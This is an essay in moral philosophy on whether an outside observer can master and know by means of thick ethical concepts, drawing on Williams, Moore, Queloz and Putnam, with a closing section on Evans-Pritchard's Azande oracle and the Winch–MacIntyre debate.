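Queloz compares the ethnographer with an actor. An actor can take on the rage of Menelaus, whose wife Helen went off with Paris, without the rage becoming his own. The comparison makes it easier to believe that someone can enter an outlook, including its feelings, and then leave it.

The comparison with an actor is less helpful in explaining how she gets things right. The actor knows what Menelaus will do next because a poet wrote it down, whereas the visitor has no script for what the villagers will say about letters. An actor who improvises is a closer match, and improvising was one of the abilities that Williams listed. But even he has more freedom than the visitor, because two actors can play quite different versions of Menelaus well, and there is no real Menelaus to correct them. The villagers can tell the visitor that she is wrong, however convincing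 her performance is.

A theatre audience also knows that the actor is acting. If the visitor joins the villagers' discussion and says that the hidden letters were unchaste, some of them may think that she now shares their outlook. To avoid this, she has to rely on them to remember that she is a stranger, or keep adding "as you would say".

### Engaged and disengaged grasp

In *Maxims and thick ethical concepts* (2006), the philosopher A. W. Moore distinguishes two ways of grasping a thick concept, which help describe what the visitor achieves. He draws the distinction while using thick concepts to suggest why Kant's maxims, the principles on which people act, have to be universalizable when other kinds of resolution do not. A person with a disengaged grasp can tell when the concept applies and can understand others who apply it. A person with an engaged grasp can do this too, but is also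 ready to apply the concept herself, and so shares the concerns that give the concept its point. Of the six abilities that "mastery" might mean, a disengaged grasp includes sorting, projecting and recognising mistakes, and, if Williams is right, some ability to explain why the concept matters. An engaged grasp adds asserting in one's own voice that the concept applies, and being moved when it does.

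Moore has since illustrated the distinction with Shabbat, the Jewish day of rest. Someone who is not Jewish can come to understand the place of Shabbat in the lives of people who keep it, without keeping it herself. The example is clear but rather easy, since anyone can work out when Shabbat begins from a calendar and the time of sunset. Learning what counts as keeping Shabbat is harder, and learning what counts as "chaste" is probably harder still.

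Some people have only a disengaged grasp because no other kind is open to them. Williams called an outlook a real option for a group if its members could live inside it in their actual circumstances without losing their hold on reality or deceiving themselves on a large scale. The life of a medieval samurai is not a real option for anyone now, so a historian who admires samurai honour can presumably grasp it only from outside. The visitor could marry into the village and come to live by its word, so her disengagement is partly a choice.

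The visitor and the villagers may not have the same concept, although Moore's distinction assumes that they do and that they grasp it differently. One could object that her concept is really *what they call chaste*, which is about how the villagers talk, while theirs is about how people behave.

But she can disagree with the villagers even when they all agree. When they all believe a false rumour about a wife, the visitor can think the wife is not unchaste. If her concept only recorded what they say, she could not think this. Or suppose the next generation stops applying the word to men. The visitor can still ask whether a particular man is chaste in the sense she learned, and remark that the village no longer cares about chastity in men. Someone might revise the objection to say that her concept is what the older villagers would call chaste if they knew all the facts. That may fit every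 case, but to find out what the concept covers she has to think about brothers and barn doors, as the villagers do, so it is hard to see how it differs from theirs.

A better reason for counting two concepts is that theirs bears on what to do and hers does not. Alan Thomas, in a reply also called *Maxims and Thick Ethical Concepts*, set aside how faithful Moore was to Kant and considered his position on its merits. As Thomas describes it, Moore holds that having a concept within a social practice brings commitments, including practical ones. If that were true of everyone who has the concept, the visitor would not have it, because she has taken on no such commitments. But according to Thomas, Moore also concedes that there is no such thing as pure practical reason, a source of reasons independent of what anyone is motivated to do. This suggests that the practical commitments fall on people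 who live by the concept. The visitor does not have to take them on, but she does have to know what they are. She would have missed something important if she had not noticed that the villagers treat an act's being unchaste as a reason against it.

On the whole, it seems better to say that the visitor and the villagers share one concept. If she later came to live by the word, she would not have to change any of her verdicts about who was chaste. And when she and a villager argue about the letters, they seem to be disagreeing about the same thing, which would be hard to explain if they had different concepts. Greenberg could accept this and still say that the visitor has not mastered the shared concept, since it gives her no reasons.

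### Where imagination might fail

The visitor may mistake her own values for the villagers'. Williams wrote that many ethical stories about the past or the exotic are fantasies that serve some of the same purposes as fairy tales, and that their tellers use other societies as a source of emblems without really thinking about those societies. A visitor who hates to see men take advantage of women might decide that the point of chastity is to protect girls. That would fit the case of the tailor who stroked his customer's neck. But the village showed no leniency to the widow who held hands with her lodger, and this visitor would have expected some, since both were old enough to know their own minds.

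New cases can expose a mistake like this only where her values and the villagers' lead to different verdicts. Where the verdicts agree, she could apply the word correctly for years while misunderstanding its point. Her success with new cases is therefore better evidence that she knows what the word covers than that she knows why it matters. She should listen to how the villagers argue and notice what they are ashamed of afterwards. She can't avoid drawing on her own experience, but that does little harm if she lets them correct her.

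Another worry is that some outlooks are too repugnant for an outsider to imagine holding. Williams said that people can understand concepts they find repellent, which is easier to accept about chastity than about human sacrifice. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* he imagined people whose culture does not allow human sacrifice meeting people who practise it. The two groups conceive of the killings differently, but he denied that the horrified group must have misunderstood something. Seeing a captive deliberately killed is enough to make them hostile. So understanding an outlook does not require anyone to stop condemning it. But a horrified person may still be unable or unwilling to imagine a priest's satisfaction from within.

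An ethnographer who cannot imagine being moved by what moves the priest may still get quite far. He is probably also afraid for the harvest and anxious to do as his father did, and neither concern is repugnant to imagine. From such concerns she might work out which captives he would think unfit to offer, and she could infer the rest from what he says without letting it move her even in imagination. She could then apply the concept to new cases fairly well while having only part of what Williams asked for. Her horror need not mean that she has failed to understand, since it may grow as she sees more clearly what pleases the priest.

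The hardest case is an observer whose emotions are quite different from those of the people she studies. Koons (2001), in *Emotions and Incommensurable Moral Concepts*, read McDowell as claiming that creatures without our emotional nature could not grasp our moral concepts. McDowell's own claim was more modest, but the stronger one is a good test of Williams's view, because it is hard to see how an ethnographer could imagine an emotion she has no inkling of.

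Koons imagined that humans sometimes do things that make every Martian nearby run away screaming and kill itself. The Martians have a concept for such acts, but humans can find no pattern in them. If a Martian warned a decent human in time, the human would take its word for it and stop. But deferring is not always acceptable. Martians might tell a man that he ought to kill his mother, citing another concept he cannot follow, and they might be unable to make sense of his protest that it would be cruel. Koons thought the man could still argue with them about what to do, by telling them that his mother does not want to die and that a person's really wanting something is at least some reason to let her have it. A stalemate would not show that there was no right answer, just as a woman still blushes even if a blind species that finds its way by echoes cannot see it.

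Koons mainly wanted to show that differences in emotion do not make morality relative, and these examples are more useful for that than for the question about mastery. A man who takes the Martians' word for what upsets them is much like Burge's patient with his doctor. He can have thoughts about their concept, but he cannot project it. Koons hoped that humans who knew Martian culture well enough might one day follow all its moral concepts, and he concluded that the role of emotion in moral knowledge does not make alien concepts unintelligible. But he doubted that anyone could rule out unintelligible alien concepts in principle. Some people whose strokes damage the left parietal lobe can no longer tell left from right or do the simplest sums, and Koons thought it likely that they had lost the concepts. Perhaps all humans lack some concept that another intelligent species would find just as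 basic.

How much this matters for the ethnographer depends on how much she has to feel. Queloz understands the sympathy Williams had in mind in Hume's sense, as feeling one's way into another perspective until one resonates with its concerns. If the ethnographer needs that kind of sympathy, a creature incapable of shame could never take up the ethnographic stance towards people who live by shame. If she only needs to know what counts as a reason for them and to reason from there, the creature might do rather well. Koons's echo-locators could presumably learn to detect a blush by the warmth of the face, and find out that people blush when caught in a lie. They would often know that a woman was blushing, and even why, without knowing what a blush looks like.

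Human outsiders seldom face anything so extreme. The visitor has often been ashamed, though never about letters. She has to imagine a familiar emotion with an unfamiliar object, which is much easier than imagining a new emotion.

### Taking the stance towards oneself

For Queloz, the ethnographic stance does more than help people understand strangers. He argues that if we could see things only from our own outlook, we would never ask whether our reasons were objective. Once we have understood other people's reasons, we can look at our own in the same way. For a while we stop responding to some of them and notice how far they reflect what we happen to care about.

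Queloz uses the ethnographic stance to interpret Williams's internalism about reasons, the doctrine that a person has a reason to do something only if he could decide to do it by deliberating soundly from the motivations he already has. Critics reply that moral reasons do not feel like that, since a man gives to famine relief because people are starving, whatever he happens to want. Queloz answers that internalism is a claim made from the ethnographic stance. It explains why the famine counts as a reason for this man, but it is not advice to consult his desires before he gives. He is right to think only about the famine while he is deliberating.

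A villager who learned to look at chastity in this way might no longer be able to take it seriously. Queloz thinks that Williams took this worry seriously in 1985 and later found an answer to it. Some explanations of a practice strengthen people's confidence in it by showing that they need it for something they care about more deeply. Williams tried to explain the value of truth in this way. It is an open question whether explaining chastity would also strengthen the villagers' confidence in it. They might be reassured to find that it keeps the peace between families, but if they found that it mainly keeps daughters obedient, the daughters might give it up. If they wanted help in finding out, the visitor might be a good person to ask, since she has had to spell out what most of them never needed to put into words.

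## The hypertraditional society and whether an observer can share its knowledge

If the daughters in the village gave up the word "chaste", they might lose some knowledge. Williams thought that people who apply a thick concept carefully often know that it applies, and that an observer can recognise this knowledge without sharing it. To argue for both claims, he imagined a society simpler than the village, which he called hypertraditional. Everyone in it uses the same thick concepts, and hardly anyone asks whether they are good concepts to use.

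Williams admitted that the hypertraditional society was artificial, since many traditional societies criticise their own practices. He left criticism out because it raises a separate question. Someone may know that a boy is brave without knowing whether their society is right to judge boys by their bravery. Williams claimed only that members of the society can have the first kind of knowledge.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the society's language as having no thin concepts, but in 1985 Williams at one point supposed that the society had some rules using words like "right" and "wrong". The difference matters for what its members' judgments imply.

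### How the headman knows

Williams used an account of knowledge on which a person knows something only if it is true, she believes it, and she is not right by accident. For example, someone who looks at a die and sees a six knows that it came up six, because if it had come up four, she would have seen a four. Williams borrowed Robert Nozick's phrase and said that such a belief tracks the truth.

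Let F stand for one of the society's thick concepts, and suppose the headman calls a boy F for something he did on a hunt. The headman believes what he says. If he learns that the boy's cousin did it, he will take it back and call the cousin F instead. So his belief can track the truth if there is a truth about who is F, and for Williams the only remaining question was whether there is one.

Williams later added an argument about advice. Scanlon reports that he followed E. J. Craig, who thought that we ask for more than true belief because we need some detectable sign of whom to rely on. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a helpful adviser, in Williams's sense, is better than others at seeing that a concept applies. Thick concepts have such advisers. For example, a man whose friend tells him that his plan would be cowardly may learn something he had not noticed. Williams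 thought that thin concepts have no such advisers. Hardly anyone who couldn't follow a professor's argument against abortion says that abortion is probably wrong because the professor is qualified in the subject.

The contrast is less sharp than this example suggests. Many believers ask a priest whether something is wrong and accept his answer. Rosalind Hursthouse, a virtue theorist discussed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that people who are unsure what to do can ask someone morally better than themselves. Perhaps such advisers mostly help by pointing out that an act would be dishonest or cruel, in which case Williams could still say that their expertise lies in thick concepts.

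The argument about advice also fits the observer well. After some years, the visitor in the village could warn a girl who had just moved there that hiding love letters in a wall would be unchaste, and the girl might be glad to find out in time. If knowledge is what a good adviser has, the visitor seems to have some of it. Yet Williams held that such an observer cannot say in her own voice what the insiders say.

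### A true statement the observer cannot make

Someone could use this restriction to argue that the headman's statement isn't true. If it were true, the observer could say so, and he should then be able to say in his own voice that the boy is F. But he won't, because F is not one of his concepts. Williams stated the principle behind this argument: A cannot correctly say that B speaks truly in making a statement unless A could also say something that amounts to the same thing. The principle may seem to follow from the truism that "the boy is F" is true if and only if the boy is F.

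Williams answered with his example of school slang, where an outsider may not call the building "Weeds" but can still say that a pupil who did so spoke truly. He also mentioned languages in which men and women have different names for the same thing. In these cases, a statement can be true even if a given person may not make it. He regarded the thick concept as a deeper example of this. The headman, unlike the observer, belongs to the culture whose members may call a boy F.

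The slang does not quite refute the principle, however. The outsider can use the building's ordinary name to say something that surely amounts to what the pupil said. Moore (2003), in *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection*, calls the analogy infelicitous for a similar reason, and cites Warren Quinn on the point. The message of slang separates easily from the words, so anyone can have the knowledge and express it differently. Williams's main claim about thick concepts was that nobody can separate the facts from the evaluation in this way, so the observer has no word of his own for what the headman knows.

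### The moon before 1969

Moore proposed a comparison with tense instead. In 1960, an astronomer could know that no one had ever walked on the moon. People today can see that he knew it and can explain how, but they cannot correctly make the same judgment themselves, because they live after the 1969 moon landing. Their position in time prevents them, rather than a rule about who may use which words. Moore suggests that an observer likewise cannot share the headman's knowledge, because the observer does not occupy the headman's ethical point of view.

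Moore thinks there is a clear sense in which nobody can share the astronomer's knowledge any more. One could object that people today can still express what he knew by saying "Before 1969, no one had ever walked on the moon". Moore answers that judgments made before 1969 did not refer to that year. The astronomer could be certain that nobody had been to the moon without knowing when somebody would go. Some philosophers conclude that his knowledge was tensed, so that no sentence anyone could use now expresses it. Moore grants that this is partly a matter of how one counts the things that people know.

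Moore admits that the two cases differ in one respect. Anyone can still say that no one has ever walked on the moon, but he will be wrong, whereas an observer who says that the boy is F need not be wrong about the boy. The observer either has come to share the headman's outlook or is acting as if he does.

A woman born in 2000 can read old newspapers and tell which claims about the moon were true on the day they were printed. She can't share the astronomer's knowledge, but she understands it as well as he did. So even though an observer can't share the headman's knowledge, this does not show that the observer would be any worse than the headman at telling which boys are F.

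Williams accepted that some pieces of knowledge do not combine into a larger body. A surface may look one colour to one kind of observer and a different colour to another. Each can know what colour he sees it to be, but nobody knows that the surface has both colours. Moore drew on Williams's book on Descartes to object to another of Williams's claims, that people can lose ethical knowledge by reflecting on it. In that book, Williams held that knowledge is of what is there anyway. If two people both have knowledge but their judgments cannot be combined, it must be possible to explain how the judgments concern the same world. Whoever gives the explanation has to reflect on both judgments. If reflecting kept her from acknowledging what the two people know, the explanation would fail. So it seems their knowledge must be able to survive reflection.

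Moore replied that one can acknowledge knowledge without sharing it. An observer can learn enough about the headman's people, and about what happened on the hunt, to see that the headman's judgment is true. To do this, he needs only to mention the concept F, not to use it. Moore says that what the observer learns will in some sense entail that the judgment is true, but he does not settle which sense. It should not mean that the observer could pick out everything F in neutral terms, since that would give Hare the neutral counterpart he wanted. Moore connects this problem with a passage in Geertz, who wanted an ethnography of witchcraft to read as if neither a witch nor a geometer had written it.

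### Gopa

The observer sometimes understands a statement well enough to deny it. If the headman says that a spell lamed a cow, he is making a claim about causes. Williams thought that an outsider could call such a claim false even if the headman had correctly followed all the local rules for detecting spells. The observer could also reject an ethical statement if it implied something he could deny in his own terms.

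A word that Gibbard invented, in Gibbard and Blackburn's *Morality and thick concepts* (1992), has become a test case for this. "Gopa" expresses a positive thick concept that the observer's language lacks. To give it some content, suppose that the headman's people call it gopa when a man burns his own grain rather than accept help from a rival clan. A man has just done so, and the headman calls the act gopa. The observer thinks it was not good. Following the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one can argue against the headman as follows:

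1. If the burning was gopa, it was good.
2. The burning was not good.
3. So it was not gopa, and the headman was wrong to say that it was.

If this argument works, the observer can correct the headman even if he is bad at telling which acts are gopa. He only needs to know that gopa entails good. If he thinks that none of the acts the headman's people call gopa are good, he can conclude that they have never known that anything was gopa.

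Williams rejected the first step. He held that people judge something good in this general sense only if they have stood back from their practices and asked whether these are good ways to assess what people do. The headman's people have never done that. Williams accepted that they think it all right, in a minimal sense, to act as they do. But he took this as describing how they live, and denied that it commits them to a further judgment that the observer could contradict.

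Williams can't show that the headman's judgment implies nothing about goodness in general just by pointing out that the headman has never thought about it. A shepherd who says he has seven sheep implies that the number of his sheep is prime, even if he has never heard of prime numbers. Williams agreed that judgments about mathematics and the stars have implications that the people making them may never have considered. So his reply depends on whether the headman's judgment is relevantly like a judgment about the stars.

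Williams described two models of these judgments. On the objectivist model, the headman's people are trying, in their local way, to find out the truth about values, as everyone else is. Their judgments then have general implications, and Williams expected that many of them would not survive once somebody considered those implications. On the nonobjectivist model, which he preferred, their judgments are part of a way of living and do not answer questions that nobody there has raised. Oddly, this means that the headman's people probably have ethical knowledge only if they are not searching for the truth about values. Gopa also cannot show which model is right, because an objectivist will accept the first step and Williams will not.

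Putnam took an intermediate position in *Bernard Williams and the Absolute Conception of the World*, from his Gifford Lectures. He imagined an Elder Jones who says that Matilda is not chaste. Putnam agreed with Williams that this remark cannot be split, as many people would split it, into a neutral description of Matilda, a judgment that it is bad to fit that description, and an unstated conclusion that Matilda is bad. But he thought such remarks do have implications in thin terms such as "bad". These views are consistent because a statement can imply that something is bad without having "bad" as a detachable part.

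The first step could also be weaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the suggestion that a thick claim implies only that something is good or bad in a certain way. An observer who deplores the waste of grain might still see something fine in a man who would rather go hungry than be indebted to his rivals. He could then agree with the headman that the burning was good in a way, and would have to contradict him only if he saw nothing good in it at all.

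### Whether thick concepts need thin ones

Williams's argument also requires that the headman can grasp gopa without grasping good. Philosophers called thin centralists deny this because they think people must understand thin concepts before they can understand thick ones. If they are right, the hypertraditional society does have the concept good, and the observer is more justified in taking his first step. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williams rejected thin centralism but gave no argument against it.

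He seems to have held the reverse view, thick centralism, on which nobody can grasp good without grasping some thick concept, such as courageous or kind. Susan Hurley similarly claimed that nobody could understand the general concept of colour without understanding some particular colour, such as red. But perhaps nobody could understand red without having some idea of colour. Dancy defends the corresponding view that thick and thin concepts depend on each other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this view would be as awkward for Williams as thin centralism, since the headman would again need the concept of good to have gopa.

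It seems that a small child could pick out red things before she has any general notion of colour, and this favours Williams. But the headman's people have to do more than pick out what is gopa. Suppose a man has to choose between burning his grain, which would be gopa, and accepting his rivals' help and feeding his children, whom it would be cruel to let starve. His neighbours may well argue about his choice, and it is hard to see how they could do so without something like the concept of what he ought to do.

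Williams could probably allow that much, since he was willing to suppose that the headman's people had words like "right" and "wrong". When a neighbour says that the man ought to feed his children, she is telling him which consideration matters more, not asking whether her people should admire gopa acts at all. So thin centralists might be right that the headman's people need some concept of what to do, but it would not follow that these people have the observer's concept of good, or that gopa entails it.

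### How reflection could destroy knowledge

Suppose the headman's people meet foreigners and begin to ask whether it is good to admire men who burn their grain. Some may no longer be able to call anything gopa in earnest. Williams concluded that in ethics "reflection can destroy knowledge", and he called this conclusion un-Socratic because Socrates thought that nothing unreflective could be knowledge. *A Humanistic Discipline* (2020), a lecture on Williams's philosophy, observes that he does not seem to have changed his mind.

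He meant that these people can no longer form beliefs of that kind, because they can no longer use the concept. When they think about what they used to believe, they see it as the observer did, as knowledge they do not share. He did not mean that the old judgments become false or were never knowledge.

Moore gave several examples of more ordinary ways that reflection can destroy knowledge. A juggler who thinks about what his hands are doing may no longer know how to go on. A flustered examinee about to write "Early Gothic" may begin to wonder why, and no longer know that it is the right answer. Reflection doesn't have to destroy the knowledge in either case, but a man who knows how to avoid facing an unpleasant truth about himself cannot keep doing so once he notices that he is doing it. Williams's claim was unusual because it concerned knowledge that something is so, like the examinee's,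 but implied that people who have lost this knowledge cannot recover it while they go on reflecting.

Colour words do not seem to be vulnerable in this way. When people learn how colour vision works, they find that it reliably helps them get around the physical world, and they go on calling grass green. Williams thought that an explanation of an ethical concept would be less reassuring. It might show that "gopa" helps the headman's people get around their society, but they could live in a different kind of society, and they want to know whether theirs is a good one. Pryor (2009) defends Williams in *Thick concepts, reflection, and the loss of ethical knowledge*, arguing that nobody can show a thick concept to be the right one to use without saying something empty or begging the question, and that people who realise this may lose confidence in the judgments they make with it.

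Moore names Blackburn, McDowell, Putnam and J. E. J. Altham among the philosophers who disagree, and says that even people who broadly share Williams's picture of ethics tend to find the slogan needlessly provocative or paradoxical. It would be needlessly paradoxical if thick concepts combined a neutral description with an attitude, as Hare thought, because people who lost the attitude could still know everything they had strictly known before and say it with a neutral word. Moore himself argued against Williams in 1991, assuming that anyone who explains how a judgment counts as knowledge must be in a position to endorse it. He later came to think that a more indirect endorsement is enough.

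Williams contrasted ethics with science, which he hoped could describe the world independently of any local perspective. McDowell and Putnam both attacked this contrast and argued that science depends on a perspective too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this would leave ethics no worse off than science in this respect, but would not make ethical truth independent of perspective. It also would not help an observer share the headman's knowledge.

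Putnam also accused Williams of a "blatant contradiction". Williams suggested that people may have no use for the language of appraisal when discussing an outlook too remote for anyone to adopt. Putnam took this language to include "true" and "false". But Williams also said that members of such a society can make true judgments and have knowledge.

Williams can answer this, because he said his relativism applied to fairly large bodies of beliefs and attitudes. An observer might decline to assess the headman's whole way of life and still say that the headman was right about the boy. Putnam pointed out that Williams contrasted ethics with phlogiston theory, an abandoned account of burning that one can still call false. But phlogiston theory is a large body of beliefs, so the contrast does not show that Williams meant to rule out calling single ethical judgments true.

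Putnam considered a simpler solution, in which the outsider agrees that an act is unchaste but denies that chastity is a virtue. He replied that traditional communities call many things unchaste that even outsiders who value chastity would not, such as a woman's being alone with her employer in a closed office. His example gives an observer good reason not to translate the local word as "unchaste" and then agree in English. But the observer can still leave the word untranslated and say that what the locals said with it was true.

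### Losing a concept or giving it up

Williams wrote that within the past two centuries modern societies have given up the concept of chastity, lost hold of it or drifted away from it. Only some of these descriptions sound like losing a concept.

On Moore's account, people learn something about history or human nature which shows that some of the beliefs behind a concept were false. They find that the concept does less than they thought, and they no longer want to think in those terms. The concept itself has not been shown to be false, since concepts are neither true nor false. Moore compares this with Euclidean geometry. Physical space has turned out not to be Euclidean, and we can imagine people eventually abandoning the Euclidean concepts. Even then, it would still be true that the angles of a Euclidean triangle add up to two right angles, and people would still have known it.

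Moore thinks that people cannot return to an abandoned thick concept out of intellectual curiosity, as they could to Euclidean geometry, because using a thick concept brings practical commitments and therefore takes some confidence in it. Suppose a people used a thick concept to draw a distinction they thought matched a genetic difference, and then discovered that there was no such difference. They could hardly go back to drawing the distinction in earnest while they remembered why they had stopped.

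Moore is nonetheless more sceptical about this part of Williams's doctrine than about the rest. His example favours it, since the discovery about genes makes the old distinction look arbitrary. If the headman's people stopped calling things gopa only because they had met foreigners who did not, they would have made no such discovery, and some of them might use the word again after the foreigners left. Williams thought that nobody could return to an unreflective life on purpose, since he would have to forget that he was trying to. But the headman's people might recover their confidence without forgetting anything, if they decided that they liked their own ways better.

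The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that people who reflect may lose their traditional concepts. Pryor more cautiously speaks of losing the capacity to believe judgments that involve the concept. Moore says that people can still understand the concept, as a historian or anthropologist might. Suppose a woman from the village no longer believes in chastity, but can say at once how her mother would have taken the hidden letters, and why. She has kept what Moore calls a disengaged grasp of the concept. It seems more natural to say that she has stopped using the concept than that she has lost it. If Williams is right, she no longer has beliefs that used to guide her, but she can still tell how the word applies to new cases and recognise when others misapply it.

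Her daughter may be worse off. She will hear the word mainly in jokes and in stories about her grandmother, and nobody will correct her when she gets it wrong. If she found old letters in the attic, she might not think to ask who had carried them. She could still learn to ask, as the visitor did, but only while someone was left to teach her.

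## The Azande poison oracle and the dispute between Winch and MacIntyre

Williams compared an observer's grasp of a thick concept with a non-believer's grasp of talk about witchcraft. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard acquired a grasp of that kind in the late 1920s, when he worked among the Azande, who live on the watershed between the Nile and the Congo. His book *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937) is the usual source for their beliefs. In the chapter *The Notion of Witchcraft explains Unfortunate Events*, he wrote that witches as the Azande conceive them "clearly cannot exist". He also wrote that he learnt "the idiom of their thought" and came to apply notions of witchcraft as spontaneously as they did.

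Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about how well E. E. Evans-Pritchard understood the Azande. Peter Winch thought Evans-Pritchard had misjudged what they were doing because he measured it against science. Alasdair MacIntyre thought Winch left too little room for the Azande to be confused.

### How the oracle worked

The Azande blamed witches for most misfortunes, but they also recognized ordinary causes. If a granary fell on people who were resting in its shade, everyone knew that termites had eaten the supports. Witchcraft explained why it fell while those people were under it. The Azande called witchcraft the "second spear", after the hunter who spears an animal second and shares the meat with the hunter who speared it first. They did not accept witchcraft as an excuse for theft or adultery. Evans-Pritchard once heard a man blame witchcraft for a lie he had told, and everybody present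 laughed.

To find out which witch was responsible, people consulted oracles. The oracle they trusted most used *benge*, a red powder made from a forest creeper. Eva Gillies describes the procedure in her introduction to the abridged edition of the book, which appeared in Portuguese as *Bruxaria, Oráculos e Magia entre os Azande* (2005). The operator mixed the powder with water and squeezed the liquid into the beak of a small fowl. The fowl usually convulsed violently. Some died, many recovered, and a few seemed unaffected. Evans-Pritchard took a sample of the powder to England, where analysis showed that it acted much like strychnine. The Pitt Rivers Museum's *Consulting the Zande benge oracle*, a note on one of his photographs, adds that people held these sessions away from their homes, for secrecy and to avoid pollution and witchcraft.

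A questioner who suspected a neighbour of adultery would ask the poison to kill a fowl if the man was guilty and spare it if he was innocent. If the fowl died, he dosed a second one and asked the poison to spare it if the first answer was true. The verdict stood only if one fowl died and the other lived, so a batch of poison strong enough to kill every fowl could not produce a guilty verdict.

People could also appeal a verdict to a higher oracle, and in the end to the king's. *Spiders In and Out of Court, or, 'The Long Legs of the Law'* notes that the king's oracle was the same in kind and technique as any other. Its verdict was final because the oracle belonged to the king.

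When the two tests disagreed, or later events showed that a verdict was wrong, the Azande had many explanations. Someone might have gathered the wrong creeper, the poison might have been old, a witch might have interfered, or the man who consulted the oracle might have broken a taboo by sleeping with his wife the night before. No one admitted to breaking the taboo beforehand, but once an oracle had "lied", everyone was prepared to believe that someone had. *Understanding in Philosophical Anthropology* (1970) quotes Evans-Pritchard's conclusion that the Azande explained the failure of one mystical notion by appealing to another.

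Few people could compare the oracle's verdicts. When a man died, his relatives made magic against the unknown witch and waited until the oracle told them that it had killed another man in the neighbourhood. But the second man's relatives also set out to avenge him. One family therefore considered his death justice while the other considered it murder, and only the princes and the king knew that the oracle had given the families different answers.

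### What it meant to call someone a witch

In one sense the Azande word for a witch was hardly evaluative. A witch had a certain substance in the body, which sons inherited from their fathers and daughters from their mothers, and which relatives could look for by opening the corpse. Evans-Pritchard (1935) reported in *Witchcraft* that the Azande took little interest in who had this substance and wanted to know whether someone was directing witchcraft at them now. Anyone might be a witch, and if anything, people treated notorious witches with more respect than they showed others.

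To say that a man was bewitching someone was to accuse him of ill will. The Azande held that hatred, envy and greed come first and witchcraft follows. When a man fell ill, his family asked the oracle only about neighbours with whom he was on bad terms. Every accusation therefore concerned a grudge as well as a misfortune. The accused man usually said that he was sorry and had known nothing about it, and blew water from his mouth as a sign of goodwill. People who wanted to avoid suspicion took care not to quarrel. So the idea of bewitching someone was action-guiding, in Williams's phrase, and the oracle gave people a way to settle when it applied.

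Unlike "chaste", the Zande concept of witchcraft has an empty extension if Evans-Pritchard was right that nobody has ever bewitched anyone. A person who had mastered its extension in the strict sense would never apply it. Evans-Pritchard had instead learnt whom the Azande would suspect and what they would accept as proof.

That raises a doubt about whether Evans-Pritchard had the Azande concept of witchcraft. MacIntyre (1964), in *Is understanding religion compatible with believing?*, concluded that two people cannot share a concept unless they agree to some degree in the judgments they make with it. Evans-Pritchard rejected every Azande claim that a particular man had bewitched another. But he could agree with the Azande that witchcraft is no excuse for lying, that a pot with a pebble left in the clay cracked because of the pebble, and that if anyone was bewitching the wood-carver Kisanga's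 bowls, it would be a jealous neighbour rather than a friend. These shared judgments seem to be enough to meet MacIntyre's condition.

### The argument about inheritance

Evans-Pritchard noticed that Azande beliefs about how witchcraft is inherited appear to lead to a contradiction. French (2011) sets out the reasoning in *Partial Structures and the Logic of Azande*. All witches, and only witches, have witchcraft substance. A witch passes it to every child of the same sex. A clan consists of people related through the male line, so if one man in a clan is a witch, every man in it is. Evans-Pritchard wrote that the Azande "see the sense of this argument" but do not accept the conclusion. In practice they regarded only a known witch's close paternal kinsmen as witches.

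Philosophers have tried to defend the Azande in different ways. Cooper suggested that they treat the claim about inheritance as neither true nor false, as some physicists treat certain statements in quantum mechanics. Salmon objected that the Azande have a post-mortem test for witchcraft substance and think it simply true that some people lack it. She and Triplett believed that the Azande give up a premise when the conclusion is unacceptable, as anyone would. Some Azande told Evans-Pritchard that the substance could be "cool" and inactive, and others told him that only very close relatives inherit it. Jennings replied that these were individuals' remarks and not settled doctrine.

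Another detail in the 1937 book supports Salmon and Triplett. When a man was proved to be a witch, his kinsmen sometimes said that he was a bastard and not a member of their clan. They would hardly have needed to say this unless they could see that the argument made them witches too. The Azande seem to have followed the argument only when it threatened them. Evans-Pritchard said that they had no theoretical interest in the subject.

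### Winch on whose standards apply

Winch thought this lack of interest was a clue to what witchcraft was for. His general view comes from *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958), which draws on Wittgenstein. Anyone who says that two people are doing the same thing needs a standard for what counts as the same, and the people who engage in an activity already have one. In the Gospel parable, a Pharisee thanks God that he is not like other men, while a tax collector begs for mercy. Whether both are praying is a religious question, so an observer cannot settle it by looking at their posture.

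Winch allowed observers to have concepts of their own, provided that these presuppose the participants' concepts. A shopkeeper may never have heard the economists' term "liquidity preference", but nobody could understand it without understanding money, profit and risk much as people in business do. In later jargon, an etic account depends on an emic one. Winch even said that a historian of religion needs some religious feeling to make sense of the movements he studies. This sounds stricter than Williams's view, though the historian's feeling need not be the one that moved the people he studies.

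In *Understanding a Primitive Society* (1964), Winch applied this view to the Azande. He agreed with Evans-Pritchard that the Azande were as logical as Europeans. But he objected that Evans-Pritchard took scientific ideas to agree with reality and mystical ones to disagree with it, as though one could make the comparison from outside every way of speaking. *Evans-Pritchard's mistake* (2014) points out that Winch was not objecting merely because Evans-Pritchard disagreed with the Azande about witches. Evans-Pritchard's definition of mystical notions already assumed that they disagreed with reality. *Witchcraft and selfcraft* quotes him defining them as notions that attribute to things supra-sensible qualities "which they do not possess".

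Winch thought the distinction between real and unreal gets its sense from a particular use of language, so to find out what believers mean by the reality of God, one has to look at how they pray and worship. Lukes makes clear in *Synopsis of Winch* that Winch rejected the view that whatever a community believes is true for it. Winch held that people must be able to check their beliefs against something independent of them, and that every form of rationality involves some demand for consistency. But he thought one has to study how people live to find out what they count as consistent.

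Winch therefore thought that the European who pressed the argument about inheritance had misunderstood more than the Azande who shrugged it off did. Wittgenstein had imagined a game which the first player can always win by a simple trick. Once somebody reveals the trick, there is no point in playing. The Azande, by contrast, heard the argument and went on consulting their oracles. Winch inferred that they had never been trying to construct a theory, since a contradiction would have spoilt one.

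Winch suggested that Zande rites might "express an attitude to contingencies". A Christian who prays for something and adds "if it be Thy will" is learning to accept either outcome, not just trying to get what he wants. A Zande depends on his crops for his relations with his neighbours as well as for food. When the crops fail, he is likely to feel resentment, and the accusation, the apology and the ritual blowing of water give everyone a way to deal with it and carry on. Winch thought that to see this, Europeans have to extend their own idea of what is intelligible, and so of what can matter in a life, and stop asking whether magic is good science.

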